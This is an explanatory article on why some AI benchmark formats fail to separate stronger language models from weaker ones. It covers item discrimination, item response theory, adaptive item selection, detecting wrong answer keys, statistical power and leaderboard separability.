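# Why some evaluation formats cannot tell weak AI models from strong ones

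## What it means for an evaluation to tell models apart

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, usually a large language model, which reads and writes text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation as "a set of tasks presented to a model" in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). People run evaluations largely to compare a new model with the last one, or one company's product with another's. The comparison can fail without any visible error when some feature of the test's format gives two models the same score although one is much more capable. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a Turing test in which people took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human about 23% of the time, and GPT-4o, a large language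 model from 2024, about 21% of the time.

### Benchmarks, judges and scores

A benchmark is a standard evaluation that many people run on many models, and each question or task in it is an item. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent a broader phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

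Exact matching works where an item has one right answer, and 81% of the benchmarks in the review used it for at least some items. Where many answers could be good, a judge has to rate them. The judge can be a person (13% of the benchmarks) or another language model, often with a written marking scheme (17%). The score is typically the share of items that the tested model got right. In a pairwise comparison, the judge instead sees two models' answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the judge prefers its answer.

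Any score from a limited number of items depends partly on luck. A model that solves 60 of 100 problems scores 60%, but another 100 problems of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and the usual 95% interval here runs from about 50% to 70%. If an evaluator repeated the test many times with fresh problems and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

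A model's "true" rate depends on which questions it is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of items from accuracy across all similar questions. The second estimate has a wider confidence interval because the choice of items adds uncertainty, so the difference between two models can be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across all similar questions. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

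### Validity, reliability and discriminating power

An evaluation's discriminating power is how consistently it gives different results for models that differ in the ability its makers want to measure. It's easy to confuse with the older ideas of validity and reliability. Validity is how well a test measures the right thing, and reliability, in its everyday sense, is how closely a test's results match when it is repeated.

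A test can give perfectly consistent scores and still fail to distinguish between models. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has 100 items. Sixty are sums that three models, A, B and C, always get right, and 40 are hard problems that none of them ever solves. Each model scores 60 every time it takes the test. Suppose also that on 100 problems of middling difficulty, A solves 30, B 55 and C 80. The first benchmark tests mathematics and gives consistent scores, but it has no item that some of these models solve and others do not. Adding more items in the same proportions would not help. With 10,000 items, the margin of error would shrink to about one point, but all three models would still score about 60%.

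Real benchmarks contain many items that separate no models. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for twelve models on 406 items about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 of the items correctly and none answered another 5, so 36.5% of the benchmark separated no pair of models. The paper also reports how many models answered each of the other items correctly. An item that *k* of the twelve models answer correctly separates *k*(12 − *k*) of the 66 possible pairs, which is 36 pairs when six models succeed and 11 when only one succeeds or only one fails. By this measure, the average item separated 22.9% of pairs. The experts who wrote the items aimed to cover the domain, which is a different goal from separating models.

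Psychologists and health researchers have argued about whether discrimination needs its own name. Hankins (2007), in *Questionnaire discrimination*, scored the answers of 14,761 people in Britain to a twelve-question mental health survey in two ways. One kept all four response options for each question (0, 1, 2, 3), and the other collapsed them into two (0, 0, 1, 1). By the usual index of internal consistency, the two scorings were about equally reliable, at 0.88 and 0.89. But the collapsed scoring put 54% of the sample at exactly zero. It also lowered Ferguson's delta, which compares the number of differences between people that a test detects with the largest number possible, from 0.96 to 0.73.

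Norman (2008), in *Discrimination and reliability*, objected that delta counts any difference at all, including error. He described stepping on two bathroom scales ten times each. The old dial scale read 100 every time, and the digital one gave ten different readings, though his weight hadn't changed. Delta is 0 for the dial scale and 1 for the digital one, which is absurd because the digital readings differ only through error. Norman argued that reliability, properly defined, already measures discrimination, since it is the variance from real differences between subjects divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Hankins (2008), in a reply also titled *Discrimination and reliability*, pointed out that a ratio doesn't show the size of its components, so two instruments with a reliability of 0.8 can spread people out to very different degrees. He accepted that only meaningful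 differences should count, and that delta is worth computing only for an instrument that is already valid and reliable.

Part of this dispute is about what "reliability" means. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) explains that guidelines in health research use "reliability" for the ability to tell subjects apart and "agreement" for identical scores on repetition, while the main American standards for educational testing use "reliability" for consistency. In the invented benchmark, agreement is perfect and Norman's ratio is zero divided by zero.

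Both men seem to be partly right. Repetition is not enough, and neither is a spread of scores unless it follows real differences. Norman's objection still applies to some measures for AI benchmarks. *Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a discriminability score that combines the relative spread of scores with the share of model pairs more than two percentage points apart. It uses the same threshold whatever the number of items, so a gap of three answers on a 100-item test would pass, though a gap that small can easily be luck.

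Nor does separating models show that a test separates them by the right thing. A benchmark that secretly rewarded long answers might rank models very cleanly, by verbosity. (Psychometrics also has a "discriminant validity", which sounds like discriminating power and isn't. As Hankins's *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?* (2008) explains, it requires a criterion outside the test.)

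### The five steps from ability to score

According to *Validity*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook, the thing being measured must exist, and variation in it must cause variation in the responses. For a difference between two models, this causal path has five steps. For example, two models might look for faults in computer programs. Both find every fault in short programs, but in long programs the stronger model finds 90% of faults and the weaker one finds 50%.

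1. **The task must call on the ability.** If every program is twenty lines long, the models tie. Tasks that are too easy, too hard or too short fail at this step. So do conversations that end before the stronger model needs its strength, and red-team attacks (deliberate attempts to draw bad behaviour out of a model) that every model resists, or that none does.
2. **The answer format must let the ability show.** A multiple-choice question with four options gives a model with no idea a right answer a quarter of the time. A tight limit on length can do harm from the other direction, by cutting off the work that would have set the stronger model apart.
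3. **The judge must notice the difference.** A person who cannot program sees two confident explanations and has no grounds for preferring either. A model judge may be in the same position when it grades models stronger than itself.
4. **The scoring must keep it.** A simple pass mark records a repair that barely works and an excellent one as the same result. Pooling many users' votes can also bury a difference, if most of the votes concern requests that both models handle well.
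5. **The sample must be large enough to resolve it.** On ten programs, nine successes against seven could easily be chance.

Losses at these steps compound. Suppose the test has 100 items and only 20 are long programs. The 40-point gap between the models shrinks to 8 points over the whole test, 98% against 90%. Suppose also that each item asks which of four modules contains the fault, and that a model picks at random when it can't find the fault. The expected scores become 98.5% and 92.5%, a gap of 6 points. If a model judge then grades the replies and gets one verdict in ten wrong at random, the expected scores fall to 88.8% and 84.0%, a gap of 4.8 points.

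Grading in bands of ten points would put both models in the eighties and hide the difference. Reporting the percentages would show a gap of 4.8 points, with a 95% margin of roughly 9.5 points either way if one treats the two sets of answers as independent. The resulting interval, about −5 to +14, is compatible with no difference and also with a large one, so it would be correct to report that no difference was found, but not that none exists. More items would fix only this last problem. With ten thousand items the gap would be unmistakable, but it would still be about an eighth as large as the gap on the programs that matter.

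### Why the answer depends on the models

A test's discriminating power therefore depends on which models are being compared. The 143 items that all twelve models passed in the Indian benchmark are useless for comparing those twelve. If a thirteenth model failed every one of them, each item would separate 12 of the 78 pairs of models. A benchmark may thus sort weak models well and fail completely on strong ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models score near its ceiling and statistics cannot tell them apart. It defines saturation relative to the best models of the moment, not to a perfect score or human performance.

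Akhtar and colleagues note that a benchmark on which the leading models cluster at a low score may also start to separate models again after developers change how they build them, as happened with the arrival of reasoning models. Evidence that a test distinguished last year's models is therefore weak evidence that it will distinguish this year's. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check that a benchmark's range of difficulty suits its intended use, and to look especially for saturation when they test the most capable models.

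### Three readings of equal scores

Two models that get the same score may be equal in the ability being tested. They may also differ in it while the format hides the difference, as in the example of the faulty programs. Or the test may measure an ability in which they are alike, while they differ in the one that matters. Ben Bergen, a co-author of the Turing test study, says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". On that view, ELIZA nearly tied with GPT-4o because the test measured the wrong ability.

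Whether equal scores mean equal ability depends partly on how the ability is defined. Two models that solve every problem in GSM8K are equal, or nearly equal, at grade-school word problems, but they may not be equal at multi-step mathematical reasoning, which the benchmark is meant to measure. Akhtar and colleagues draw a similar distinction for saturated benchmarks. When scores converge at the top of a valid test, the models may have mastered the task. The convergence may also come from noise or from items that lack depth, in which case models that look identical could still differ in robustness or in how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

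Scores alone cannot show whether the format hides a difference between models or the test measures the wrong ability. Harder items, a better judge or a larger sample may reveal a hidden difference, but an evaluator who is measuring the wrong ability needs a different test.

When a benchmark hides a real difference between two models, a buyer who treats them as equal mostly risks wasting money or getting worse results. A company that sees a cheap model tie with an expensive one will sensibly buy the cheap one, and may then find that it fails on long or unusual jobs that the benchmark never included. The same mistake can mislead people who track AI progress, because scores that level off near the top of a benchmark could mean either that models have stopped improving or that the benchmark can no longer measure their improvement.

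In safety work the mistake is more serious, because "no difference" is often the reassuring answer. A developer's finding that a new model is no better at some dangerous task than a model already on the market may count in favour of release, but it should do so only if the test could have detected an increase. Comparisons of how well models resist misuse have the same weakness. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having produced the unwanted behaviour, is only an estimate of another quantity. They add that confidence intervals account for sampling variation but not for systematic mismeasurement. They imagine a study that defines an unsafe response as one containing the word "hibiscus". Although this definition is precise, nearly every model would score close to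 zero in every run, and the tie would be no evidence that the models were equally safe.

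## How test theory measures what one question can distinguish

Researchers now use two methods from educational testing to tell whether the stronger or the weaker language models passed an item, which a count of the model pairs it separates can't show. The older method compares results on each item with results on the rest of the test. The newer one, item response theory, fits a curve to each item.

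### Comparing an item with the rest of the test

The item-rest correlation measures how closely models' results on one item (1 for right, 0 for wrong) are related to their total scores on all the other items. A value near 1 means the models that pass the item also do well on the rest of the test. A value of zero means success on the item has no linear relation to success on the rest. A negative value means weaker models tend to pass the item more often than stronger ones.

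Suppose six models score 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 on the rest of a test. The correlation between passing an item and these scores is 0.88 if only the top three models pass, −0.88 if only the bottom three pass, and zero if only the weakest and the strongest pass. If all six pass, the correlation is undefined, because the formula divides by the spread of results on the item, which is zero. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of 871 art-history items, had 40 items of this kind. It graded the others on a closely related measure, calling values of 0.30 or more good, values from 0.10 to 0.30 fair, and anything lower poor.

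*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applied the method to 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects, using the answers of 66 models from before November 2023. For three of these items, the paper sorts the models into six equal groups by their score on the other items and plots how often each group answered correctly. Item 496 has a correlation of 0.84, and success on it rises with overall performance. Items 55 and 374 have correlations near zero or negative, and some models with high scores on the other items did worse on them.

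A low value can come from an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key or a clue in the wording. It can also come from a sound question on a topic that the rest of the benchmark barely covers, so a low value is a reason to review the question before deciding whether to delete it.

The same researchers analysed 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a successor to MMLU with more wrong options and expert review, using 72 models from after June 2024. A smaller share of items discriminated poorly than in MMLU, as MMLU-Pro's designers had hoped, but many were already very easy for these models. The comparison is imperfect because the two benchmarks were analysed with different models. However, when the researchers compared items of similar difficulty, MMLU-Pro kept its advantage in most difficulty bands.

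A single correlation also does not show at what level of ability an item separates models. In the example of six models, an item that only the strongest model passes has a correlation of 0.65, lower than the 0.88 of the item that the top three pass. Yet only the first item separates the best model from the second best. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that flag odd items from associations between responses, because their scores do not describe how an item's discrimination varies across the range of models.

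### The curve of a single item

Item response theory gives each model an ability, written θ, and each item a difficulty, *b*, on the same scale. A formula then turns the distance between them into a chance of success. The simplest version, the one-parameter model, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where *e* is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One unit above, it is 73%, and two units above, 88%. A harder item has the same S-shaped curve, shifted to the right.

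The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers often set the average ability of the models they analyse to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 3 then means three standard deviations above the average of those models.

The two-parameter model adds discrimination, *a*, which sets how steep the curve is:

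P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

With *a* = 2, the chance of success rises from 12% for a model one unit below the item's difficulty to 88% for a model one unit above it. With *a* = 0.5, it rises only from 38% to 62%. At *a* = 0 the curve is flat, so strong and weak models have the same chance.

The three-parameter model adds a floor, *c*, for lucky guesses:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a question with four options, *c* might be 0.25. The curve then starts at 25% instead of zero, and a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. This floor leaves less room for scores to differ, mostly among weak models. Some researchers add a fourth parameter, a ceiling below 100%, for items that even a very strong model may miss because the question is vague or the answer key is wrong.

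A computer program estimates these numbers from a table of which models answered which items correctly. It searches for the abilities and item parameters that make that table most probable.

### Where on the scale an item gives information

The curves make it possible to calculate how precisely a test measures a model of a given ability. In the two-parameter model, the information that one item gives about a model is

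I = a² × P × (1 − P)

P × (1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so an item gives the most information about models whose ability matches its difficulty, and almost none about models that are nearly certain to pass or fail it. If a model's answers are independent of one another once its ability is fixed, the information from different items adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate, or the typical size of its error, is then one divided by the square root of the total information.

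Take a test of 100 items, each with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.

| Ability of the model | Chance of success on each item | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 88% | 42 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 7.1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The margin of error is ten times as large at ability 3 as at ability 0. Two models with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 would score about 27 and 73 on this test, a difference that is easy to see. Models with abilities of 2.5 and 3.5 are just as far apart, but their expected scores are 99.3 and 99.9, and almost half the time both would get every item right.

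Even the standard error of 1.01 understates the uncertainty, because the formula is an approximation that works best when a model has a fair number of both successes and failures. A model with an ability of 3 has a 78% chance of a perfect score, and a perfect score sets only a lower limit on the model's ability.

Adding more of the same items is a very inefficient remedy. Reducing the standard error at ability 3 to 0.1 would take about 10,000 of them, but only 100 items with a difficulty of 3. A test with 50 items at each difficulty would have a standard error of about 0.14 at both abilities and 0.24 halfway between them.

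The formula also implies that a more discriminating item can give less information about some models, because a steep curve concentrates its information in a narrow range of abilities. For a model with an ability of 3, an item with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1 gives more than four times as much information as one with *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, because the gentler curve has not yet flattened out.

### Fitted curves on real benchmarks

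In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted four-parameter curves to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. The bottom row of the table shows a similar case.

Their rankings of the 11 benchmarks also show that a benchmark can rank high for average discrimination and low for average information, or the reverse. GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, ranked second for discrimination and last for information. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, ranked last for discrimination and first for information.

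Zhou and colleagues then tested how this affects the choice of items by comparing the rankings from different subsets with a ranking from two public arenas, where people vote for the better of two answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With the weaker models left out, the full set of 41,871 items reached only 0.24, while the 1,000 items with the most information reached 0.90. The 1,000 most discriminating items reached 0.38, and the models' scores on them had a variance of zero to four decimal places. Those items separated strong models from weak ones but barely distinguished the strong models from each other.

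The improvement from 0.24 to 0.90 is impressive but rests on very few models. The values are consistent with a comparison of seven models, or 21 pairs, in which the number of pairs ranked in agreement rose from 13 to 20. The researchers also chose the items using answers from the same models they then ranked, so the result does not show that the chosen items would rank new models equally well.

Some benchmarks do include harder questions. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) found difficulties from −2.06 to 5.67 in part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark on which models answered the average item incorrectly in 83% of attempts. The imprecise estimate there was at the low end of the scale, where GPT-4o scored about −1.8 with a wide confidence interval, which the paper attributes to unusually low or inconsistent results. These figures are not directly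 comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues because each study's scale depends on the models it tested.

### Choosing items to suit the model

If an item's information depends on the ability of the model taking it, different models should get different items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, built a system that does this. They used the answers of 102 models to fit two-parameter curves to six benchmarks. The system gives a new model one item, estimates its ability from the result, and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of items. The second item is easier if the model fails the first and harder if it passes.

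Hofmann and colleagues tested the system on six models in training, using between 61 and 94 saved versions of each. They checked whether a result on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same ability, and how much results varied between successive versions.

| Method, with 50 items per benchmark | Average error in predicted rank | Fluctuation between versions |
|---|---|---|
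| Random items, scored by accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random items, scored by estimated ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive items, scored by estimated ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from scoring by ability, while most of the gain in steadiness comes from the choice of items. With 500 items, the error in rank was 8.3 for the adaptive method and 9.1 for random items scored by accuracy, so much of the benefit for prediction is that a short test can predict about as well as a long one. The adaptive method still had less than half the fluctuation, at 4.9 against 10.2.

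The method also detected differences that plain accuracy missed. During the last 30% of its training, OLMo2-7B, a small open model, showed no consistent upward trend in accuracy on 500 random items from the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. But its ability, as estimated from 500 adaptively chosen items, kept rising to the end. HellaSwag still had items that could measure the improvement, but random samples mixed them with many items that the model already answered correctly.

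That remedy works only while such items exist. The program assigns the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved. A model stronger than all 102 would quickly reach these items, and the fitted curves would not show which of them were harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the curves regularly with newer models.

Other researchers have used item statistics to shorten tests without adapting them to each model. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues defined discrimination differently, as how much more plausible the right answer becomes to a model that "knows" the item than to one that doesn't. They estimated MMLU-Pro scores from 2.5% of its items, with an average error of 1.2%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* similarly reports predicting the performance of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks from 1–3% of the questions. These results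 save money and show how repetitive benchmarks are. But if two models tie on the full benchmark, a short test that accurately reproduces its scores will also show them tied.

### Using odd items to find wrong answer keys

When an answer key is wrong, strong models tend to agree on the true answer and lose the point, while weak models sometimes pick the answer marked correct by mistake, so success on the item falls as ability rises. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to detect wrong answer keys. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven families of benchmarks. For each item they fitted two curves, one in which a very strong model always agrees with the key and one in which it never does, and compared how well each explained the answers.

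Among the 200 items that most favoured the "never" curve, 95% of those with a clear best answer had the wrong answer marked as correct. For example, the reference answer to a question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. In all, the method flagged 874 items, of which 81% either had a wrong reference answer or were too subjective to have a single answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

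The simple item-rest correlation did nearly as well as the new method. Of the 100 items it ranked most suspicious, 98% had wrong answer keys, the same as for the new method, though the share fell to 88% for its top 200. The simple correlation may therefore be enough for a quick check of a benchmark's worst items.

These percentages depend on the judgments of GPT-5.4, a language model that weighed the arguments of several strong models. Land and Bikel reviewed the top items by hand and found that this judge sometimes endorsed the answer key when "subjective" would have been a fairer verdict. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the result for the top 100 items unchanged, but that does not rule out errors that strong models share. If strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, their responses show the same pattern that a wrong key would produce. Land and Bikel therefore treat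 the flagged items as a queue for human review.

Wrong answer keys reduce an item's discriminating power because they give points to weaker models, which narrows the gap between weak and strong ones. Adaptive testing seems to avoid most wrongly keyed items even though it doesn't screen for them, because its formula selects for steep curves and these items rarely have one. Hofmann and colleagues counted an average of 0.01 known wrong keys per adaptive test of 100 MMLU items, compared with 0.75 per random test.

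### How far to trust the estimates

Every item parameter is estimated from a particular set of models, often a small one. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise item estimates than the large samples used in human testing. Asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise in its answers but adds no new test-taker. In their formulas, estimating difficulty also involves dividing by discrimination, so when a curve is nearly flat and discrimination is close to zero, a tiny change in the data can greatly change the difficulty estimate.

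In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested four estimation methods on artificial data under 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that scale better could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve.

Zhou and colleagues used the same type of neural network as one of the four methods, and they had only 12 models, eight strong and four deliberately weak. Their estimates stayed fairly stable when they refitted the curves on random subsets of items, but every refit used the same 12 models, so this didn't test whether 12 were enough. Their broad finding that most items are too easy for the best models probably holds, since raw scores would show much the same thing, but their exact difficulty estimates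 for individual items deserve little trust.

Larger samples of models give more encouraging results. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* repeatedly drew 72 models at random from a pool of 122 and recomputed its simpler statistics for MMLU-Pro. The new values correlated with the original ones at 0.99 for difficulty and 0.97 for discrimination. When Land and Bikel halved their panel to 57 models, 97% of their detector's top 100 items still had wrong answer keys. That share fell to 85% with 15 models and 71% with seven.

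The number of models tested can also overstate the evidence. Many models share training data or descend from the same parent, so their mistakes overlap. A hundred near-copies of one model would provide little more evidence than one. Land and Bikel excluded models whose patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more, but still warn that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent ones.

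The one-parameter and two-parameter models also assume that one number can describe an AI model's ability, so an AI model with higher ability has a better chance of answering each item correctly. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,348 AI models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Two of the AI models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, yet OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

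Luo and colleagues kept the single scale for overall ability and difficulty, but also placed each model and item on a map. A model's chance of success also falls with its distance from the item. Items with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "A", were often close together. Some models did better when the correct answer was one they tended to give. In one pair with similar totals, one model was about 30 percentage points better on a task's items when the answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of these tendencies from the scores, two models that had been 14 correct answers apart moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. An item can therefore separate models sharply by something other than the ability it is meant to test.

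Hofmann and colleagues also tried curves with several dimensions of ability and got worse results than with one dimension per benchmark. The two findings are compatible, because a single number may predict ranks well on average and still misdescribe the two models someone is choosing between.

Discrimination also changes when a benchmark is translated. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted separate curves to translations of the same items, using 102 models on a mathematics benchmark in 11 languages and 103 models on a version of MMLU in seven. Items that were hard in one language tended to be hard in the others, with an average correlation of about 0.48 for mathematics in the two-parameter model, but the average correlation for discrimination was only about 0.10. Noise seems unlikely to explain the low correlation, because estimates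 from two separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language.

This instability also affected item selection. Dhar and colleagues kept the most informative half of the MMLU items and used them to rank AI models left out of the fitting. With the one-parameter model, which leaves out discrimination, the ranking typically matched the full benchmark's ranking perfectly. With the two-parameter model, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.83. An evaluator who translates a test should therefore re-estimate discrimination in the new language, and may do better to select items by difficulty alone.

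## Sample size and noise

A test with too few questions can fail to separate two models, even if the questions are well chosen. Suppose one model would correctly answer 90% of all questions of some kind and another 92%. On a random sample of 100 such questions, each score typically differs from the model's true rate by about three percentage points, and the weaker model ties or beats the stronger one roughly a third of the time.

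### How many items a difference needs

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if it exists. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none, and aim for 80% power. If two models have true success rates p₁ and p₂, and each takes its own random sample of items, the number of items needed per model is approximately

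n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The term in square brackets is the variance that luck adds to the two scores. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². An observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold for 80% of observed gaps to exceed it.

For 90% against 92%, the bracketed terms add up to 0.09 + 0.0736 = 0.1636 and the squared gap is 0.0004, so each model must be tested on about 3,200 items. Telling 91% from 92% would take about 12,200, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The number of votes an arena needs grows in the same way. The formula is unreliable very close to 0% or 100%, so it can't be relied on for a red-team test with zero observed failures.

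Many benchmarks are small. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models scoring near 50% on it would have to differ by about 11 points to reach significance on separate samples. If the true gap were exactly that size, about half of all such tests would still fail to find a significant difference.

### Comparing models on the same items

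Most benchmarks give every model the same items. This makes a comparison between two models more precise, because an unusually hard selection of items lowers both scores. Items that both models pass or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores, so only items that one passes and the other fails show which is better.

Suppose only the 92% model succeeds on 5% of items, only the 90% model succeeds on 3%, both succeed on 87%, and neither succeeds on 5%. The variance in the formula becomes 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.02² = 0.0796, and about 1,560 items are enough.

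| Items | Power with separate samples | Power with the same items |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | 11% |
| 500 | 20% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 61% |
| 3,200 | 80% | 98% |

The gain depends on how much the models' successes overlap. If they were unrelated, only the stronger model would succeed on 9.2% of items and only the weaker on 7.2%, and the number of items required would return to 3,200. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the reduction "free" because questions that are easy for one language model tend to be easy for others.

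McNemar's test applies this idea to pass-or-fail results. If two models are equally good, each item on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. On 500 items, we would expect the models in the example to split their 40 disagreements 25 to 15. Forty coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the result (p = 0.15) isn't significant. On 1,560 items, the expected split is 78 to 47, and chance would produce one at least that uneven less than 1% of the time.

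The choice of statistical test can determine whether a difference between two models is significant. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding models 280 chains of 20 successive programming requests. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 187 chains and Claude Opus 5 completed 170. A test that treats the two models' results as independent samples gives p = 0.16. McNemar's test, which accounts for both models attempting the same chains, uses only the 59 chains that exactly one of them completed (38 by Opus 5.5 and 21 by Opus 5) and gives p = 0.036.

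Deleting the items that every system solves or every system fails adds no statistical power, although it makes the systems on a leaderboard look further apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They rescored the top thirty entries on only the 209 issues that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but McNemar's test still found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of adjacent entries.

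When scores include partial credit, evaluators often use a paired bootstrap instead. A program randomly draws as many items as the benchmark has, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It records the difference between the two models' scores on that draw, then repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences forms the confidence interval. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that both models must be rescored on the same draw, because comparing two separately computed intervals ignores the correlation between their results.

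### Testing many pairs at once

A leaderboard of 28 models contains 378 pairs. If all 28 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still declare about 19 pairs different on average. Holm's correction guards against this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and applying a stricter threshold to each. The smallest must fall below 0.05/378, the next below 0.05/377, and so on. Once one fails, neither that pair nor any after it counts as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the pairs declared different.

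A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the evaluator looked at. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, therefore tests every pair before it adjusts the p-values, and users can't correct only for the pairs they report.

Guarding against false differences reduces a test's power to detect real ones. Reaching 80% power at a threshold of 0.05/378 takes nearly three times as many items as at 0.05. Among the 435 pairs in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found 194 significant differences before Holm's correction and 41 after it. Most of the 153 pairs that lost significance may well differ, but the corrected test doesn't establish that they do.

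### Separability

Separability is the share of model pairs that an evaluation distinguishes statistically. An early use was in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (April 2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from users of the Chatbot Arena voting site. LMSYS, the research group behind that site, counted a pair as separated if the models' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Among 20 models of the time, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, while MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark with 160 prompts, separated 22.6%.

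The comparison does not isolate the effect of sample size, because Arena-Hard had harder prompts and a different scoring method as well as more prompts. LMSYS warned that a benchmark can separate models with high confidence but rank them in the wrong order, so it also measured agreement with the rankings from human votes. When it replaced the GPT-4 Turbo judge with Claude 3 Opus, separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement with the human rankings fell from 89.1% to 66.7%.

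Researchers now compute separability in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for compact models that read images, uses the paired bootstrap. It separated 97% of 861 model pairs, compared with 44–80% for earlier benchmarks. When limited to the same number of items as each earlier benchmark, it still separated 81–88%, so its extra items explain only part of its lead.

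Some leaderboards give each model the range of ranks it could hold given the uncertainty, instead of a single rank. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models solve mathematics problems that the other models wrote. The average model's range spans about five places, and the model listed fourth could be anywhere from third to eighth. About 39% of the 559 valid problems did not help separate the models, because every model that tried them succeeded.

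### What leaderboards in 2026 could separate

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. Comparing confidence intervals separated 155 of the 378 pairs of models, and McNemar's test with Holm's correction separated 154. The benchmark can tell good models from poor ones, but neither method separated any pair among the five highest scorers that ran under the same conditions, even though their scores ranged from 82.2% to 92.7%.

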